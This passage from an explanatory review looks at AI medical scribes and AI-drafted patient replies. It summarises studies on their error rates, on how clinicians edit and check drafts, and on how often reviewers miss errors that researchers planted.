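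The simulation was small, and a physician had edited the scripts for clarity, so real conversations might produce more errors. The residents had just spoken the doctor's lines, so they were better placed than most clinicians to find errors. They may still have missed some, since nobody gave them a list of what was wrong.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 real outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco, in which 470 doctors used the scribe Abridge between June 2024 and October 2025. The doctors could type a comment about any note in the app, and they did so for 467 notes, fewer than 1%. The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety and grouped the rest by topic. The largest group, 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medicines, including misspelled names, wrong doses and invented details. Another 59 (15.1%) were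 mostly about discussions the note had left out, such as the options for surgery, and 37 (9.5%) were about mistakes over who had said what or who was in the room.

These comments can't be used to calculate an error rate. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any, and one doctor wrote 151. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to come mostly from one specialist. Dai and colleagues also point out that doctors may correct an error without reporting it, and doctors can comment only on errors they notice. The UCSF data therefore show that readers in ordinary practice notice some invented details, wrong doses and omissions, but not how many they miss.

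### Are clinicians' own notes any better?

The census had no human-written notes for comparison. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration ran a study that did, which the University of Washington describes in *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). They recorded five simulated primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the audio. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, without knowing which were AI-written. Human notes scored higher in all five cases.

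The gap between human and AI scores varied widely by case. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) lists three cases with significant differences, scored out of 50: back pain (43.8 for humans, 20.3 for AI), chest pain (42.2 and 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 and 32.8). According to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, the back pain recording had background noise, and the clinician and patient wore masks in the chest pain case. The software's difficulty with poor sound therefore probably explains part of the gap, but the humans worked from the same recordings, and clinics are often noisy. Across all the cases, HealthDay (2026) reports, AI notes trailed human notes most on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of 5.

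The humans had some advantages. According to The Hospitalist, they were not writing in a real clinic with other patients waiting. Nobody edited the AI notes before the raters saw them, so the scores apply to drafts, not signed notes. The rating scale is also less objective than its decimals suggest. When two people used an earlier version of it on 220 emergency department notes, their scores had a correlation of only 0.07, according to research that Fox and colleagues cite. Such poor agreement could obscure a small difference but would not easily produce a 23-point gap.

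Other comparisons are more favourable to AI. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports an outpatient trial in which AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, though only 18 pairs were compared. The AI notes scored higher on organisation and thoroughness but slightly lower on accuracy. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI notes matched those of human scribes for adults but not for children.

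*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in the scribe sold by Suki AI, the researchers' own company. The study compared AI notes with physicians' notes for 97 recorded visits. Specialist reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, yet overall they preferred the AI note more often (47% against 39%). Readers evidently like a thorough, well-organised note even when it contains more invented material. Someone reviewing quickly could take good organisation as a sign of accuracy, but it was not a reliable sign in these notes.

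The 20% for physicians, like the study by Berdahl and colleagues, is a reason not to use human notes as an answer key. Researchers often grade AI notes against the clinician-written reference notes that come with the British and American consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to the census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare 98 of these reference notes with their transcripts. It found at least one material discrepancy in every note, meaning one that could change how someone understood or treated the patient. The British notes averaged 10.7 and the American ones 7.1. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

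Those numbers are not comparable with the 31.3% for AI notes, though they look far worse. A single model audited the reference notes under a strict standard, and no second reviewer tried to refute its findings. The British notes are also deliberately short, so omissions were inevitable. Even with omissions excluded, the British notes averaged about 4.8 material discrepancies each, and the American notes 3.0. Some of these may be defensible inferences that a panel like the one in the census would not have counted as discrepancies. The audit still strengthens the case for checking AI drafts against the conversation rather than against another person's note.

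### What a reader needs to notice an error

Whether a reader can spot an error depends largely on what they have to compare the note with.

| What the reader needs | Who has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The page alone | Any reader | A temperature of 13.7°C appears among the vital signs |
| Memory of the visit | The clinician and the patient | An ECG (heart tracing) still to be arranged appears as done |
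| The source | Anyone with the audio or transcript | A blood-sugar result of 7.7% becomes 7.0% |
| The earlier chart | Anyone who opens it | The patient forgets an old drug allergy, and the draft records none |

Some errors are visible on the page because they contradict common sense or another part of the note. The first three examples come from the census. One scribe attributed a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother, although the history section of the same note was correct. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. The notes recorded the splint as applied, and in some notes this contradicted the plan. A nurse or a patient could catch such errors weeks later, but only by reading closely enough to compare two sections.

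Other errors are clear only to someone who remembers the visit. In the census, a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, but the note recorded that the patient had been advised of those risks during this visit. Rebecca Andrews, a physician interviewed for TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, had a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the AI scribe recorded that the patient was a vegetarian.

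Memory may be less help with omissions. Biro and colleagues argue that a wrong statement gives the reader something to recognise, whereas to find an omission the reader has to recall the detail unprompted, perhaps after seeing several more patients. This is plausible, but their simulation did not test it. Some omissions are visible on the page too. One of their residents noticed that an ear examination did not state which ear. Still, omissions were 88 of the 127 errors at MedStar, and a reader without the source or a good memory of the visit would probably miss most of them. (AI models set to check notes do far worse on missing facts than on invented ones, Fox and colleagues found.)

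Clinicians often need the recording to check exact values. Few will remember at the end of the day whether a patient said 7.7 or 7.0, and both are believable. Andrews gives the example of "do" and "don't", which sound alike, so mistaking one for the other reverses an instruction. Sometimes the recording is not enough. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin, a drug the patient might urgently need. If the clinician does not remember the answer, someone has to ask the patient again.

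Checking the source takes time. The independent clinician who assessed 16 suspected errors for the census had the note, the transcript and a quotation pointing to each problem, and still spent a median of two minutes on each. The longest check, of a missing diagnosis, took nearly 14 minutes because the clinician had to go through the whole transcript to be sure. Checking every statement this way would take many times longer than the minute or so per visit that scribes save.

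Errors that only the earlier chart can reveal are the least studied. If a patient forgets an old reaction to penicillin and reports no allergies, a note that says the same matches both the clinician's memory and the recording. The census could not detect such errors because its reviewers treated the transcript as the truth. A scribe with access to the chart might catch the conflict, or it might copy an outdated entry into the new note.

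### What uncaught errors do later

An error in a signed note can also spread without copy-forward. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a letter without new data, lists several other ways: referrals summarise the note, billing codes and disease registries draw on it, and other AI tools take it as input. If the draft leaves out shortness of breath, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it.

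In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested the last of these routes. They added AI-written text to the records of 300 hospital admissions from a database that predates AI-drafted notes. Other language models then read the records and wrote the section of the discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues added AI summaries of earlier notes to the record, as might build up in a hospital that uses such tools every day. When these summaries made up a quarter of the record, all seven models that read it wrote summaries slightly less like the clinician's own. When they made up half, an AI evaluator scored the main model's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the same amount of copied human notes was added instead. This modest drop was about half as large as the ordinary variation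 between two runs of the same model. Human notes that a model had only rephrased did no measurable harm, so the problem was probably what the AI summaries included or left out rather than their wording.

The other experiment is closer to the problem of a missed error. Simply because a patient keeps asking, a clinician may write that a cancer is unlikely to have come back, and a model may turn this into a diagnosis under consideration. To imitate such mistakes, Liu and colleagues had a model add to a record a diagnosis it did not contain, worded as an open possibility. They compared the resulting summary with one from an otherwise identical record.

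The main model repeated 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of the unrelated ones. Rates for five other models ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The models almost always kept the hedge, and stated the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. Standard measures of summary quality did not detectably change, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would not have noticed the repeated diagnoses.

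A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the main model's cases and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those reappeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. These numbers are small, and the researchers planted the errors instead of collecting them from real scribes. They used only models they could run on their own computers, not the strongest commercial ones, and followed each error through a single summary.

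A hospital clinician would be expected to review that summary before signing it. But checking it against the chart would not expose the error, because the chart contains the same unsupported diagnosis, in a note that a colleague has already signed.

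## How much do clinicians change before they sign?

Scribe software can easily measure the edit rate by comparing each draft with the signed note and counting the words that changed. Finding the errors left in signed notes takes more work, because a person has to spend several minutes checking each note against the recording. A pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians reported errors and the supplier counted edits, gives reason to doubt that a low edit rate indicates rubber-stamping or that a high one indicates careful review.

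### Errors and edits at UC Davis

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health volunteered to use an ambient scribe. They produced 7,545 notes with it, between 10 and 809 each. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked each physician to assess 20 of their own drafts. Most assessed fewer, and the final sample was 356 drafts. Physicians typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit.

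For each draft, the physician reported any omission, hallucination, biased language or "accidental inclusion" (something said in the visit that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person). The physician then rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Omissions were the most common problem, followed by hallucinations (11.5% of drafts) and accidental inclusions (9.3%). Most errors were mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one rated 4 or 5. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another wrongly recorded a patient as having diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

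The physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the true share of dangerous drafts may be higher than 5.3%. They presumably corrected the errors they rated as dangerous, but Taylor and colleagues do not compare the reported errors with the signed notes. The pilot therefore gives no value for *c*, the share of faulty drafts that reviewers correct.

The supplier could provide edit data for only 960 notes because of technical problems. It calculated the edit rate by dividing the number of words that physicians added, deleted or replaced by the length of the finished note. The median edit rate was 9.0%, and physicians signed 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%) without changing a word. Individual physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

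If serious errors were as common in those 143 notes as in the assessed drafts, seven or eight of the notes went into the record with an error that could seriously harm the patient. But the edit data are also consistent with there being none, if the physicians read all 143 and left them unchanged because they were sound.

High edit rates are just as ambiguous. Physicians reported no error above the negligible level in 68% of the drafts they assessed, yet they edited 85% of the notes with edit data. If both samples are typical of the pilot, physicians edited at least 53% of all notes despite finding no error above that level. The three ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 drafts they assessed a perfect score, but they had the highest edit rate of any specialty, a median of 34.4% across 21 notes. The family doctors, who did report errors, changed a median of 8.3%.

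### What an edit rate counts

Edit rates can mislead partly because of how they are calculated. A physician who adds 50 words to a 150-word draft has an edit rate of 25% by the supplier's formula, although every word of the draft survives. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports a similar pattern in 248 notes, where doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. These additions may repair omissions, or they may supply examination findings that nobody said aloud. A physician who corrects one wrong dose in a 500-word note changes only 0.2% of it but may prevent an overdose.

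Suppliers and developers often report how much of the draft clinicians keep, rather than how much they change. *KnowBench* (2026), a benchmark for clinical AI, puts this share at 97.99% but warns that "acceptance is not correctness". Some of the kept text may be template wording that clinicians never meant to touch. The software also bases each draft on the note from the previous visit, so some of the kept text is copied from that note. The percentage covers only finalised documents, and *KnowBench* gives no figure for how many drafts clinicians abandoned before signing.

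Figures for the share of drafts that clinicians leave untouched have similar problems. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026), clinicians in Hawaii reported how much of each draft they had edited. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* (Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with corrected versions in Catalan primary care. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, 2026) has the largest collection of logs. It studied a Swedish health care provider and had co-authors from the scribe's supplier.

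| Setting | Drafts without edits | Complication | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Davis | 143 of 960 (15%) | Edit data exist for only 13% of the pilot's notes | Taylor and colleagues |
| Hawaii | 104 of 494 (21%) | Clinicians estimated their own editing | Harvey and colleagues |
| Catalonia | 26% | Tired or busy clinicians may have overlooked errors | Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues |
| Sweden | 138,196 of 376,596 (37%) | Clinicians may have discarded the draft, or edited it later in the record system | Sanmark |

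The Swedish figure is the highest, but it is the least useful for judging sign-off. Some of those clinicians may have accepted the draft unchanged, and others may have discarded it and written the note themselves, which is the opposite of rubber-stamping.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals track unedited notes over time as a sign of changing vigilance. A trend is more useful than a single figure, because a jump in a doctor's share of unedited notes from 10% to 60% in a month is worth asking about. However, an improved version of the software could cause the same jump.

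### What clinicians are trying to fix

Guo and colleagues asked their 30 clinicians at UC Irvine why they edit. The clinicians, most of them frequent users of the scribe Abridge, looked at real examples of edits and explained what would have led them to make such changes. Guo and colleagues sorted the answers into four purposes:

| Purpose of the edit | Clinicians who mentioned it | Example |
|---|---|---|
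| Make the note professional and quick to read | 26 of 30 | A question about black stool becomes "patient denies melena" |
| Make it specific and complete enough for the specialty | 25 of 30 | The clinician adds symptoms that the patient said they did not have |
| Meet billing, coding and legal standards | 25 of 30 | "It's not lupus" becomes "low suspicion for lupus" |
| Correct inaccuracies | 17 of 30 | The draft links a drug for overactive bladder to recurrent urinary infections |

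Accuracy comes last in the table, but this makes the editing look more cosmetic than it is. The table counts how many clinicians raised a subject, not how many edits they made, and it spreads what a safety researcher would call errors across several categories. A clinician who adds a symptom the patient denied having is repairing an omission, but Guo and colleagues count this under completeness. The lupus edit may correct an overconfident draft, or it may protect the doctor in case the diagnosis turns out differently, which is how one of the clinicians described it.

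The edits look more substantial in a companion study of their content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, coded 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Orders, tests and procedures featured in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medicines in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9% (one edit could count under several headings). Only 11.6% concerned terminology and 7.2% style. In one example, a draft gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the final note gave it as 500 mg.

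Clinicians who edit drafts often change the medical content, not just the wording. This is good evidence against the idea that review is just a formality. But the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and the coders compared drafts with final notes rather than with recordings, so the results don't show how many errors reviewers missed.

At Irvine, too, few clinicians seem to accept every draft unchanged. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, counted lay and clinical terms in 71,173 pairs of draft and final sections. Of the 207 clinicians with enough sections to classify, 4 left the counts unchanged in every section, 28 edited very heavily and 175 fell in between. The method tracks terms from a dictionary, so it can miss a changed number or a deleted "not". Lay terms fell by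 28% and clinical terms by 29%, which suggests that much of the editing is cutting. A clinician who deletes a rambling paragraph may remove a hallucination without noticing it, or remove a fact that the next doctor needed.

Edits can also make a note worse. The formula for rubber-stamping assumed that reviewers add no errors, but *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026), also from Irvine, suggests that this is too optimistic, at least for tone. About 21% of draft sections contained a term from a list of stigmatising language, and the share rose after editing because clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced passages added hedges more often than they removed them. This is consistent with their complaint that drafts turn "possibly"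 into a definite diagnosis, but they may also hedge from habit or for legal protection.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested in a simulation whether doctors' edits improved AI-drafted notes. Primary care doctors supervised g-AMIE, an AI system that held the initial consultation and drafted the note. The doctors often edited the notes, mostly to shorten them. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited versions and found no statistically significant improvement in measures such as the appropriateness of the diagnoses and management plans. The evaluators agreed poorly with one another, which could have hidden a modest benefit. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the amount of editing as a measure of safety.

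### How long do they spend?

In most studies, AI drafts have saved clinicians little time, though a reviewer who barely looks at them should save a great deal. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), the best-designed of these studies, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working for two months. Compared with the usual-care group, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could easily be chance. Physicians in both scribe groups said they "occasionally" came across clinically significant inaccuracies.

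These averages cover all of the physicians' notes, but the physicians used the scribes in only about three out of ten visits. If the whole Nabla effect came from those visits, writing time for them fell by roughly a third. That is a real saving, but far less than one would expect if the physicians were signing drafts without checking them.

The saving mentioned earlier, 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time, comes from a large multisite study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026). Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes and 6,772 who did not at five American academic centres. Adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per eight scheduled hours, while the other clinicians' time rose from 2.55 to 2.66. About half of the apparent saving is therefore an increase that the adopters avoided. Those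 who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved more, about 27 minutes.

Total time in the record system fell by 13 minutes, less than the 16-minute fall in documentation time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other work, including checking documentation for accuracy. This interpretation is hopeful, and they did not measure how clinicians used the time. Adopters also saw about half a patient more per week. Clinicians at four of the five centres chose whether to adopt the scribes, so adopters may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis could not account for.

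In emergency care, AI did not reduce the time clinicians spent actively editing notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* includes a comparison of 164 clinicians who wrote some notes with AI and some without. Their median editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 minutes without, a difference that chance could easily explain. They finished AI-assisted notes hours earlier, when the visit was fresher in their memory.

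None of these studies isolates the time between opening a draft and accepting it, though Sanmark comes closest. For the 236,153 notes that clinicians edited inside the scribe, the median time from the first edit to the last was 93 seconds. This time did not shrink with experience, staying at about 84 seconds both in clinicians' first two months and afterwards, so it gives no sign that vigilance was fading.

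But the 93 seconds doesn't measure reading time, because the clock started at the first edit and kept running through interruptions between edits, such as phone calls. A clinician who read a draft carefully for three minutes and found nothing to change would count as having spent no time on it. When Sanmark included unedited notes as zeros, the median dropped to about 20 seconds.

Clinicians using the Catalan scribe pressed a button to start and end each review. Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues found that reviews took 15.2% as long as the consultation on average, or about a minute and a half after a ten-minute visit. However, they excluded reviews shorter than ten seconds or 2% of the consultation because they thought these were probably misuse of the button. Clinicians might have clicked without reading in those excluded reviews, so the average can't be used to judge how common that was.

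### Is that enough time to check a note?

In the emergency department study, the estimated time to read 44,589 words of AI notes was 3.1 hours, a rate of about 240 words per minute. At that speed, the study's median draft of 168 words takes 42 seconds to read. A clinician with 93 seconds could read it and still have time to fix several things from memory.

Longer notes leave clinicians less time to make corrections. In the Hawaii pilot, progress notes by frequent users averaged 6,121 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which would take over four minutes to read. These clinicians spent an average of 5.6 minutes in notes per appointment, down from 7.1 before the pilot, so one full reading would leave about 80 seconds for writing and corrections. Most of them probably don't read the whole note, and they may not need to, since progress notes usually include imported results and template text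 that the scribe did not write. Still, the notes were 7% longer than before the pilot, and clinicians spent 21% less time on them.

Simulations suggest that people work more slowly when they are asked to work on a draft properly. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in one simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

Clinicians therefore have time to check a draft against memory, at least for short notes, but not to check every statement against the source. Replaying one 15-minute consultation would use up almost the whole daily saving that Rotenstein and colleagues measured, and searching transcripts is slow too, as the scribe census showed. Clinicians can look up a few points, such as a dose or an allergy, but this helps only if something in the draft makes them doubt it.

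### Replies to patients

When AI drafts replies to patients' messages, clinicians seem much more willing to reject them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health care professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 using audit logs, which list who did what in the record system and when. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the model, and the professionals preferred concise, informative drafts.

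The 19.4% figure suggests that professionals didn't rubber-stamp every draft, but that depends on what it is a share of. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the figure covers all of those drafts, professionals started nearly every reply they sent from an AI draft. The more natural reading is that they were selective, because the researchers describe use as low and worry about the burden of reviewing unwanted drafts.

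Clinicians who reject many drafts do not necessarily check the ones they keep. A nurse may discard one draft because it is too long, then send a shorter one without noticing that it is wrong. The doctors who supervised g-AMIE in simulated consultations accepted drafts far more often, approving its messages to patients, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

A team at Dartmouth estimated how much editing drafts would need if clinicians insisted on saying what they would have said themselves. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, had a language model match each AI draft with a reply written by a clinician. They calculated two shares:

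- *P* (precision), the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply and could stay
- *R* (recall), the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers

They then combined the two shares into a single score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either share is low. The best commercial model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro (since superseded), had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. To turn its draft into the clinician's own reply, someone would have to delete 80% of the draft and write 57% of the reply from scratch. The combined score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

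Clinicians' own replies also did poorly on this test. When the team used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. Competent clinicians evidently answer the same message in very different ways, so most of the predicted editing reflects personal preference rather than mistakes. A clinician could therefore reasonably send a draft that differs greatly from what they would have written.

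Some differences do matter clinically. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special training or instructions did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the AI draft was necessarily false, so a reviewer looking for false statements might have sent it.

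No clinician edited any of these drafts, because the hospital did not allow the team to use its models for live messages. The claim in Dartmouth's headline that AI mistakes can take up doctors' time is plausible, but the team did not test it and has left measuring editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that a draft would help doctors substantially only if they needed to edit less than 30% of it. If clinicians in practice edit far less than the Dartmouth estimate predicts, one explanation would be that the drafts influence what they say, for better or worse.

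### Telling reading from clicking

Together, the low use in New York, the clinical edits at Irvine and the unchanged editing times in emergency departments make it very unlikely that all clinicians rubber-stamp every AI draft. But some clinicians may still check little, or most may check some notes and skim the rest. A hospital would need several kinds of record to find out.

| Record | What the hospital could learn | What would remain uncertain |
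|---|---|---|
| The draft as first displayed, and every later version up to signing | What the clinician changed, and whether they used the draft at all | Whether each change was a correction |
| When the clinician opened, scrolled through and signed the note | Whether they signed too quickly to have read it | Whether they were paying attention |
| When the clinician opened the transcript or recording | Whether they looked anything up | Whether they checked the right passage |
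| Recordings of a random sample of visits, kept until after sign-off | Which drafts were wrong, and which errors survived | Errors that only the earlier chart would reveal |

Much of the data needed to study clinicians' edits already exists. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, audit logs in nearly all record systems capture who viewed which parts of a chart, when, and what they changed. Cho and colleagues obtained both drafts and final notes from such records. The Swedish scribe logged whether clinicians transferred each note to the record, although Sanmark's team did not receive that information for individual notes. In Hawaii, the supplier kept recordings and transcripts for 30 days, long enough to check a sample after signing.

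Timing data can show that a clinician didn't read a note, but can't confirm that they did. A clinician who signs a 1,000-word note five seconds after opening it has not read it, but one who signs after five minutes may have read every line or been doing something else. The Swedish product makes this harder to judge because it has a mandatory review period before clinicians can transfer a note, so someone who isn't reading has to wait as long as someone who is.

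The hospital could estimate *c* only from the sampled recordings, and it would need many of them. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, a sample of 100 visits would include about five such drafts, too few to judge anyone's review. If staff compared 1,000 notes with their recordings, the sample would include about 53. Even then, if clinicians had corrected half of those, the hospital could estimate *c* only to within about 13 percentage points. Planting errors requires far fewer notes, because the researchers can put an error in every test draft.

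## How many known errors do reviewers catch, and why do they miss the rest?

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors in drafts. Biro's team at MedStar Health, which also ran the scribe simulation that averaged 2.9 errors per note, did this with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In their study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, physicians missed two thirds of the flawed replies on average.

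### Four flawed replies

The team recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with an AI-drafted reply to each, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

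- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately fix any given error. Only five flagged the child's ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four replies, and the other 19 sent at least one that still contained an error. The one who corrected all four may have been unusually careful, or lucky. If each physician had an independent one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 caught all four.

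Many of the physicians who missed an error had edited the reply. For each flawed draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unchanged, but 65% to 75% left the error in, so 20% to 40% edited the draft but missed the error. A hospital that monitored only edit rates would have counted these replies as reviewed.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. At least 17 of the 18 physicians who called them trustworthy had just sent a faulty reply. Their opinion is understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error and nearly everyone found the drafts helpful. Still, a hospital can't use clinicians' confidence in a tool as evidence that they are catching its mistakes.

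Two of the errors were wrong statements and two were omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught roughly the same share of each kind, between a quarter and a third. This is a little surprising, since omissions should be harder to notice.

### From messages to visit notes

The study doesn't show that clinicians also miss two thirds of the errors in visit notes. At most 7 of the 20 physicians caught any one error, and with so few people the true catch rate for that error could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The study also tested only four errors, which can't represent everything that goes wrong in AI drafts. One of them, outdated vaccination advice, tested whether physicians knew the current guidance, and some may have let it through because they would have given the same advice themselves.

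A clinician signing a visit note has a large advantage over the physicians in the simulation, because the clinician was at the visit. The instruction to start aspirin in the UC Davis draft for a patient with ankle pain contradicted a plan the physician had made hours earlier. The simulated patients were fictitious, so the physicians had no memory of a consultation to compare with the draft.

However, the physicians in the simulation had the patient's message, which was the source for much of what they needed to check and included the signs of ketoacidosis. A clinician reviewing a visit note may have no source to look at, or may have to search the transcript of a whole conversation. If physicians miss an emergency described in a short message, it is hard to be confident that they would notice when a note omits a symptom mentioned in a 15-minute visit.

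Errors were also more frequent in the simulation than serious errors seem to be in practice. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained errors, about four times the 5.3% of drafts in which physicians at UC Davis reported a potentially serious error. If people search less carefully when they rarely find anything, reviewers in clinics could catch a smaller share of errors than those in the simulation did.

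The simulated setting could bias the result either way. The physicians may have taken less care than usual because no patient could come to harm, or more because researchers would look at their work. In live use, clinicians can also ignore a draft. They used about 20% of drafts in earlier deployments, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, and the ones they discarded may have included some of the worst.

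In the 2018 study of dictation, which gives the closest figure from real notes, physicians corrected about 47% of the notes that reached them with a clinically significant error. O'Kane and colleagues report a larger improvement from human review of speech-recognised notes, with clinically significant errors falling from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those percentages match the 2018 study's counts, so the drop includes errors that professional transcriptionists removed before any physician reviewed the text.

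### Replies that drift towards the draft

A catch rate covers only errors defined in advance. A draft can also change what a clinician decides to tell the patient even when no one would mark any of its sentences as wrong.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, studied six radiation oncologists in Boston. The oncologists answered questions from simulated cancer patients, first in their own words and later by editing drafts from GPT-4, a model now long superseded. Each oncologist handled 26 of the 100 cases at each stage. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

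Physicians who had not written any of the replies then sorted their content into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The mix of content in the edited replies differed from that in the replies the oncologists wrote unaided (p < 0.0001), but not detectably from that in the drafts (p = 0.81). The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' own replies. They less often included instructions to seek care or an explanation of what the doctor would do next.

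The oncologists also agreed more on clinical content when they had drafts. Their agreement was barely better than chance when they wrote unaided (0.10, where 1 is perfect) and rose to 0.52 with drafts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own.

This isn't necessarily bad. The oncologists were told to make each draft acceptable, so they had no reason to delete sound advice just because they wouldn't have written it. Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that they also judged 58% of the drafts safe and usable without edits. But in 12 of 156 assessments, they said that a draft could cause severe harm or death if sent unedited, usually because it misjudged how urgent the problem was. The most worrying differences between the drafts and the oncologists' own replies also concerned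 urgency. Since the oncologists identified these dangers themselves, the study can't show how many others they missed.

Nine eye surgeons in India explained why they leave AI drafts unchanged. For *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), they answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question received three answers: one written from scratch, one from an AI draft that the doctor could edit directly, and one that the doctor revised by instructing the model. When editing directly, the doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before taking a head bath, but he kept the draft's advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong".

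The surgeons seem to have read the drafts. The reported averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. These drafts were about 60 words long, which takes about 15 seconds to read. The surgeons also corrected plain falsehoods. When a patient asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, the AI answered no. Sharma and colleagues describe two surgeons' corrections to this reply, and both surgeons removed the false answer.

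Leaving the drafts mostly alone also produced better answers. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been written, rated the directly edited answers more accurate and more complete than those written from scratch. They rated 7 of the edited answers harmful, compared with 14 of the answers the doctors wrote themselves. A reviewer is therefore often right to defer to a good draft. But the same habit lets a bad draft through, and a reviewer who has learned to accept "not completely wrong" may not notice that the draft is bad.

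### Readers who are looking for errors

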